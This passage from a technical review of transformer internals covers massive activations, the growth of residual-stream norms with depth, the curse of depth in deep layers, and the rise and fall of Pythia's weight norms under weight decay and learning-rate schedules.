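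Another variant replaced RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh, which squashes each coordinate separately, so an outlier can't rescale the others. The largest activation fell to 73, but the model trained only at a much lower learning rate, and its loss was about 0.25 higher. Adding gates to attention and after each Dynamic Tanh step, which restores a form of rescaling, narrowed the loss gap to 0.018. A gate after ordinary RMSNorm reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and slightly lowered the loss.

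Sun and colleagues, however, found that their 7-billion-parameter model performed as well with Dynamic Tanh as with RMSNorm, and that Dynamic Tanh reduced its largest activation from 3,818 to 153. The learning rate may explain the disagreement, since outliers may be most useful when each training step is large. Qiu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0043 for their baseline and had to reduce it to 0.0005 for Dynamic Tanh, whereas Sun and colleagues' baseline used 0.0003.

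The Adam and rescaling explanations are compatible. RMSNorm's denominator depends only on the total length of the vector. A component of size 100 spread evenly over 768 coordinates adds about 3.6 to each, but it contributes as much to the length as a single value of 100. A model could therefore rescale its activations without any visible outlier. Adam helps explain why the large component settles on one coordinate, and rescaling may explain why the model has a large component at all. Qiu and colleagues also trained their gated models with Adam, so Adam doesn't produce very large outliers in every architecture. They leave open why training benefits from rescaling.

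McClendon and colleagues suggest how Adam keeps these coordinates large. Weight decay steadily shrinks the weights that write to them towards zero. In Pythia, the raw gradients on those weights are far too small to offset this, but they are persistent, and Adam divides them by their own small typical size, which amplifies them enough to outweigh the decay. Chance seems to determine which coordinates become large. Three Pythia 410M models trained from different random seeds had no top-three coordinates in common, although in the run the researchers followed most closely, the eventual top three were in place by about step 4,000.

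### The rise and decline during training

Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, followed massive activations through nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For each layer they divided the largest activation by the median, averaged the ratio over ten texts, and fitted this curve to its value at training step t:

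ratio = A · e^(−λx) · log(x) + K, where x = γt + t₀

The logarithm describes the ratio's rise, the exponential describes its decline, and K is the level the ratio approaches in the long run. Fitting the five parameters separately to each of 188 layers gave a mean R² of 0.984, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Predicting the parameters from a model's architecture was harder. The best method predicted K well, with an R² of 0.85, but could hardly predict γ, which largely determines when the ratio peaks.

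In the early and late layers, the ratio peaked within about the first 60,000 steps and then fell. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues believed they were the first to record this pattern. They don't cite Conjecture, which had described a rise, peak and decline in Pythia's largest activations in February 2023. They also found that the ratio in the middle layers was still rising when training ended. This seems to contradict the decline Conjecture described, since the middle blocks had the largest outliers.

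The two measures can move in opposite directions, however. In one layer of the 51-million-parameter model, McClendon and colleagues saw the massive activation peak near step 20,000 and then begin to shrink, while the ratio climbed to about 400 because the median was falling faster. The same could have happened in Pythia's middle layers, but confirming it would require plotting both measures on the same checkpoints.

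Weight decay explains much of the decline. When McClendon and colleagues restarted training from a checkpoint near the peak, the median activation kept growing without weight decay. With weight decay, it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate decreased as usual. The massive activation was noisier and levelled off at a constant learning rate. Stronger weight decay also made it peak earlier and lower, and quadrupling the decay roughly halved the peak. In Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, the largest activation reached 12,275 without weight decay, more than three times its usual size.

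At the standard setting, the weights that write the massive activation kept growing while the activation fell, so shrinking weights alone do not explain the decline. McClendon and colleagues could not establish why these weights produced less activation as they grew.

### Does a model need massive activations?

A trained model often depends on its massive activations. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) set the six largest activations in Pythia 160M to zero, and accuracy fell from 41% to 21%. Zeroing six random activations had almost no effect. But a model that has adapted to massive activations may fail when they are removed, even if it could have learned to work without them.

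Sun and colleagues tested that possibility by training a model that normalised each block's output as well as its input. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, and the model predicted text slightly better. Attention sinks remained about as common. This is strong evidence that a model can perform well without very large activations, at least at the size and training length tested.

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, argues that the outliers are functional. They may form because the residual stream has to serve as both a workspace and the place where the model keeps its answer. To separate these roles, Vemula gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a second, protected stream and had them make their final prediction from that stream alone. An outlier concentrated on the first token appeared in the protected stream too. A penalty that discouraged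 writing to this stream made the outlier more persistent across layers, but it remained much smaller than in a standard model.

Those results are evidence against the shared workspace as the cause, but they don't show that the outlier is necessary. Vemula also trained a standard 290-million-parameter model with normalised queries and keys. The outlier shrank by about three quarters and was no longer concentrated on the first token, yet the model reached nearly the same prediction error.

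Massive activations could still help in ways that prediction error doesn't capture. One proposal is that they keep gradients from growing too large during training. Many later tokens attend to the first one, so their gradients accumulate there, and normalisation divides the total by the size of the first token's vector. When McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates one at a time, the vector shrank and the gradient grew proportionally. But removing the largest coordinate changed the vector's size by only about 5%, so in their small model the protection came from many coordinates together.

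Fahradyan and colleagues propose that massive activations help a network resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to its input chosen to cause errors. They argue that a very large value moves a representation away from the boundaries at which neurons switch on or off, so a small change is less likely to push it across one. During the training of Pythia 160M, massive activations and resistance to attacks rose together. Zeroing the six largest activations reduced the share of predictions that survived an attack from 6.6% to 1.0%, but this comparison again uses a model that had already come to depend on them. Attacking models trained with small activations from the start, such as Sun and colleagues', would test the proposal more directly.

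## How do norms change with depth and during training?

### Growth from block to block

Conjecture found that in GPT-2, the matrices that write to the residual stream, attention output and MLP output, have larger norms in later blocks. The norms of the query, key and MLP input matrices, which read from the stream, either stayed about the same across blocks or started very large and soon dropped. GPT-2 small and medium had much larger weights than large and XL, whose writing weights also grew far less with depth. Conjecture did not explain either pattern.

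In May 2023, Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner measured the norm of the residual stream itself. Heimersheim had noticed that it grows through the layers of GPT-2 small, and Turner had separately noticed the same in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks, the norm rises by about 4.5% per block from block 5 to block 41, or about 4.9-fold in total. They left out the start-of-text token, whose norm follows a different curve. In most other models they tried, the norm also grew exponentially over long stretches.

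This is surprising because LayerNorm keeps the blocks' inputs the same size. If their outputs also stayed the same size, each block would add a smaller percentage to the residual stream than the one before. To sustain 4.5% growth, a block's attention and MLP outputs must together be at least 4.5% as large as the stream if they point in the same direction as it. If they were perpendicular to it, they would have to be about 30% as large, since √(1 + 0.3²) is about 1.044. Heimersheim and Turner found the outputs too small for that, so they must point partly in the stream's direction.

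They considered two explanations. Later blocks might have weights that produce larger outputs from any input of the standard size. Alternatively, the inputs to later blocks might differ in a way that LayerNorm doesn't remove, such as the number of features they contain. For example, if two vectors have the same length but the first activates one neuron strongly and the second activates two, the second will produce the larger output.

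To separate these explanations, they tested the weights on inputs that did not depend on the block. For each of the 25 attention heads in a block, they multiplied the value and output matrices to get the map from a token's vector to the head's output. The norm of this product is the typical size of the head's output for a random input. It grew exponentially with depth, at about the same rate as the real attention outputs. But they had merged the LayerNorm gains into these matrices, so some or all of the growth may come from the gains. The test also ignored which tokens each head attends to, and it predicted outputs about five times too large.

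Heimersheim and Turner fed the MLPs random vectors of the standard size. The outputs grew at the required rate from block 30 to block 43, which again suggests that the growth is built into the weights. But none of the norms of the MLPs' separate weight matrices and biases grew at that rate. The share of active neurons did rise exponentially from block 5 to about block 20, even on random inputs. Matrix norms may not reflect this, because whether a neuron activates depends on its bias and on how its weights line up with the input.

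These results suggest that the growth comes from the weights rather than the inputs, but the evidence is incomplete. The two MLP findings cover different ranges of blocks, and random vectors are a poor substitute for real inputs because they activated about four times as many neurons. The results do help explain how GPT-2 XL's residual stream can grow strongly even though Conjecture found little growth in the weights that write to it. Larger LayerNorm gains and a larger share of active neurons can both increase a block's output without changing the norm of its output matrix.

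### Why the stream might grow

Heimersheim and Turner favor the explanation that LayerNorm makes old content hard to delete but easy to outweigh. To erase a vector v from the stream, a block must add −v at exactly the right size, but it receives only the rescaled stream, so it can't directly measure v's size. Writing new content at a slightly larger scale and letting LayerNorm shrink the old content along with everything else is easier. At 4.5% growth per block, anything in the stream loses half its relative size in about 16 blocks.

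*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a similar argument. If L layers have each added an independent vector of length 1, the stream's length is about √L, and the next layer must write a vector of about that length to overwrite it. If every layer writes a vector whose length is a fixed fraction of the stream's current length, the stream grows exponentially.

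Some EleutherAI models, including some in the Pythia family, don't fit this account, because their norms fall in the last layers. Heimersheim and Turner had expected the norm always to grow. They suggested that a model may learn to predict the LayerNorm scale well enough to cancel some content after all. A commenter noted that the drops occur in the last two layers and suspected that the tokenizer and unembedding were involved. The outlier dimensions might also explain the drops, since Conjecture saw them shrink in Pythia's final blocks. A few huge coordinates can dominate a norm, so shrinking them would lower it even if all the others kept growing. Plotting the norm without those coordinates would test this.

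Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, predicted that if old content fades, blocks should depend mainly on the blocks shortly before them. Joseph Miller tested this on GPT-2 XL by letting each layer read only the outputs of the previous k layers. As k increased, the model's loss fell from nearly 9 towards its normal value of 3.14, with the steepest drop between k = 10 and k = 25. This looks like fading, but Turner noted that some of the improvement comes from restricting fewer layers, since a limit of 25 layers doesn't affect the first 25.

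### Does growth waste the later layers?

The growth of the stream may explain why later layers contribute little, as Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*. They removed one layer at a time from models including LLaMA2, DeepSeek and Qwen3, without retraining, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Removing a layer beyond about the 18th often made little difference. In BERT-Large, which normalises the stream after each addition rather than before each block, the deep layers mattered most. Two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalised showed the same contrast.

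The paper's explanation starts from LayerNorm, which divides the stream by its standard deviation, σ. When σ is large, a given change in the stream barely changes a block's input, so the block passes the stream on almost unaltered. But this holds only if the block's output grows more slowly than the stream. In GPT-2 XL the outputs grow roughly in proportion to the stream over most of the model's depth, so exponential growth alone doesn't make a late block ineffective. The paper's abstract describes the growth in variance as exponential, but its proof shows only that the growth is between linear and exponential.

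Sun, Song and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input to layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ. It slowed the growth and improved models of 130 million to 7 billion parameters, but later results cast doubt on the reason for the improvement. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that the method did not noticeably increase the use of later layers and concentrated computation earlier in the network. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, trained networks of up to 512 layers and found that LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while the standard arrangement kept improving up to 256.

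The basic association has held up better. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026), deeper models of the same width ended with higher variance, and their layers were less effective and more redundant. This result is a correlation, since adding layers changes more than the size of the stream.

Another approach is to stop adding layer outputs with equal weight. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes the problem as dilution, in which each layer's share of the stream shrinks as the total grows. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) gave each layer a weighted average of earlier outputs instead of their sum. The model computes the weights, which add up to 1, so the average doesn't grow just because there are more layers. In a 48-billion-parameter model, this made output sizes more uniform across depth and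 improved performance on every task tested.

The Chinese company Moonshot has since used the method in Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July 2026. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports a small, consistent improvement for about 4% more training cost. But the method may encourage outliers. When Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, added it to an already trained Llama model and continued training, the kurtosis of the activations rose from about 3 to between 50 and 70 in most layers. A model trained with the method from the start might behave differently.

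### The rise and fall of weight norms

During Pythia's training, the norms of the MLP weights rose quickly, peaked between steps 20,000 and 40,000, and then declined. Conjecture found that the decline was smaller in larger models, and in the 1.4B model the curve nearly levelled off. The norm of the embedding matrix also rose and then slowly fell. The norms of the attention weights followed a similar pattern but varied much more between blocks, and those of the QKV matrices in the final blocks grew especially large.

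Most MLP biases rose, then levelled off well above their starting values. LayerNorm gains usually fell in block 0 and rose in later blocks, roughly in order of depth. LayerNorm biases rose for almost all of training, and rose most in the early blocks.

Conjecture also measured how far each matrix had moved from its initial values. For the MLP and attention output matrices, this distance largely followed the norm, as expected when the trained weights are much larger than the initial ones and the starting point has little effect on the distance. The MLP input matrix in block 0 moved much less than the others, perhaps because it acts as an extension of the embedding. The QKV matrices changed abruptly at about step 20,000. In the 410M and 1.4B models, some blocks jumped away from their starting values and then levelled off. In the 1B model, a few blocks began to move away steadily and were still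 doing so at the end of training.

Conjecture attributes the rise and fall to weight decay. The initial weights are too small for the task, so they grow quickly. Once the model's representations have stabilised, decay favours smaller weights that give the same predictions. Training usually exempts LayerNorm parameters from decay, so larger gains could make up for smaller weights.

The algebra allows this, because halving a reading matrix and doubling the LayerNorm gains and biases in front of it leaves the result unchanged. Writing matrices have no gain after them, but shrinking them, their biases and the embeddings by the same factor shrinks the whole residual stream, and the next LayerNorm restores its size. The rising gains in later blocks and the shrinking embeddings fit this account, but the falling gains in block 0 don't. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer*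 similarly suggests that, because training restrains the weights, the gains probably produce the larger outputs of later layers.

Pythia's settings allow a rough check on whether decay was strong enough. In the usual form of weight decay for Adam, each update multiplies a weight by 1 minus the learning rate times the decay coefficient. Pythia's coefficient was 0.01, and the learning rates come from *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). In the first release, which Conjecture used, three of the five models trained on batches twice as large and so made half as many updates. The last column shows how much decay would shrink a weight over the whole run if its gradient were always zero.

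| Model | Peak learning rate | Updates | Shrinkage from decay alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.0010 | 143,000 | 54% |
| 160M | 0.0006 | 71,500 | 21% |
| 410M | 0.0003 | 71,500 | 11% |
| 1B | 0.0003 | 143,000 | 21% |
| 1.4B | 0.0002 | 71,500 | 8% |

Decay was strongest in the smallest model and weakest in the largest, which matches the pattern Conjecture saw. The 1B model allows a sharper test because, if decay drives the decline, its norms should fall more than those of the 410M model, even though it is larger. Learning rates also affect how fast weights grow, so the table isn't enough to show whether decay is the cause.

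McClendon and colleagues' runs without decay provide more direct evidence, but about activations rather than weights. To confirm the explanation for weight norms, someone would need to retrain a Pythia model without decay and track the weights and gains together.

### Is the timing due to the learning rate?

So much changes between steps 20,000 and 40,000 that Conjecture wondered whether warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises to its peak, ended then. One of Pythia's designers replied in a comment on the February post that warm-up took the first 10% of training, which would end it at step 14,300. The configuration that Biderman and colleagues published gives a lower figure, apparently 1%, or about 1,430 steps. This configuration is for the retrained models that replaced the first release, but Biderman and colleagues don't mention warm-up in their list of changes between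 the releases.

On either figure, warm-up ended before step 20,000. The learning rate then followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak. With a 1% warm-up, it would still have been at about 96% of the peak at step 20,000 and 85% at step 40,000. The schedule doesn't change abruptly around those steps, although the gradual fall in the learning rate could contribute to the later decline in norms.

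The models used different batch sizes, and EleutherAI labelled the checkpoints by the amount of text processed, so "step 20,000" means 10,000 updates for the 410M and 1.4B models but 20,000 for the 1B model. The QKV matrices changed at about the same label in all three, so the timing seems to depend on the amount of text seen (about 42 billion tokens) or the fraction of the schedule completed, rather than the number of updates. These runs can't distinguish between the first two explanations, because every model went through the text and the schedule together.

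### Late-forming singular directions

Conjecture inspected the tokens tied to Pythia's leading singular directions and found no clear themes until long after the weight histograms had settled. Even after interpretable directions appeared, their meanings kept drifting. The number of exact matches with the final token lists rose roughly exponentially towards the end of training, and larger models showed more agreement.

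The rise in matches is weak evidence that the representations form late. Any slowly drifting quantity is most like its final state just before the end, and the falling learning rate makes the last checkpoints especially similar. Exact matching is also strict, because when two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can rotate or swap their directions while the matrix does almost the same thing. The lack of clear themes early in training is stronger evidence, but it was judged by manual inspection.

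### Other data and other seeds

Conjecture compared the full-data and deduplicated 1.4B models and found that the MLP norms rose and fell with very similar timing and size, often block by block. The QKV norms differed more, and their shift at step 20,000 was much sharper in the deduplicated model. Removing duplicates changes which text a model sees at a given step, so the similar MLP curves are unlikely to come from one unusual stretch of text. An effect of the data on the QKV matrices is more plausible, because the sharpness of their shift differed between the two models.

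The ten-seed Pythia runs make better tests possible. *PolyPythias* (2025), which introduced them, reports that training is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. For the 160M size, EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1* page also lists three runs with separate data seeds and three with separate weight seeds. If the QKV shift at step 20,000 happens at a different step when only the data order changes, the text is responsible; if not, the schedule or the amount of training is more likely the cause. The ten seeds would also show how much norm curves vary by chance, but only up to 410M, so they can't show whether the near-absence of a decline at 1.4B is typical.
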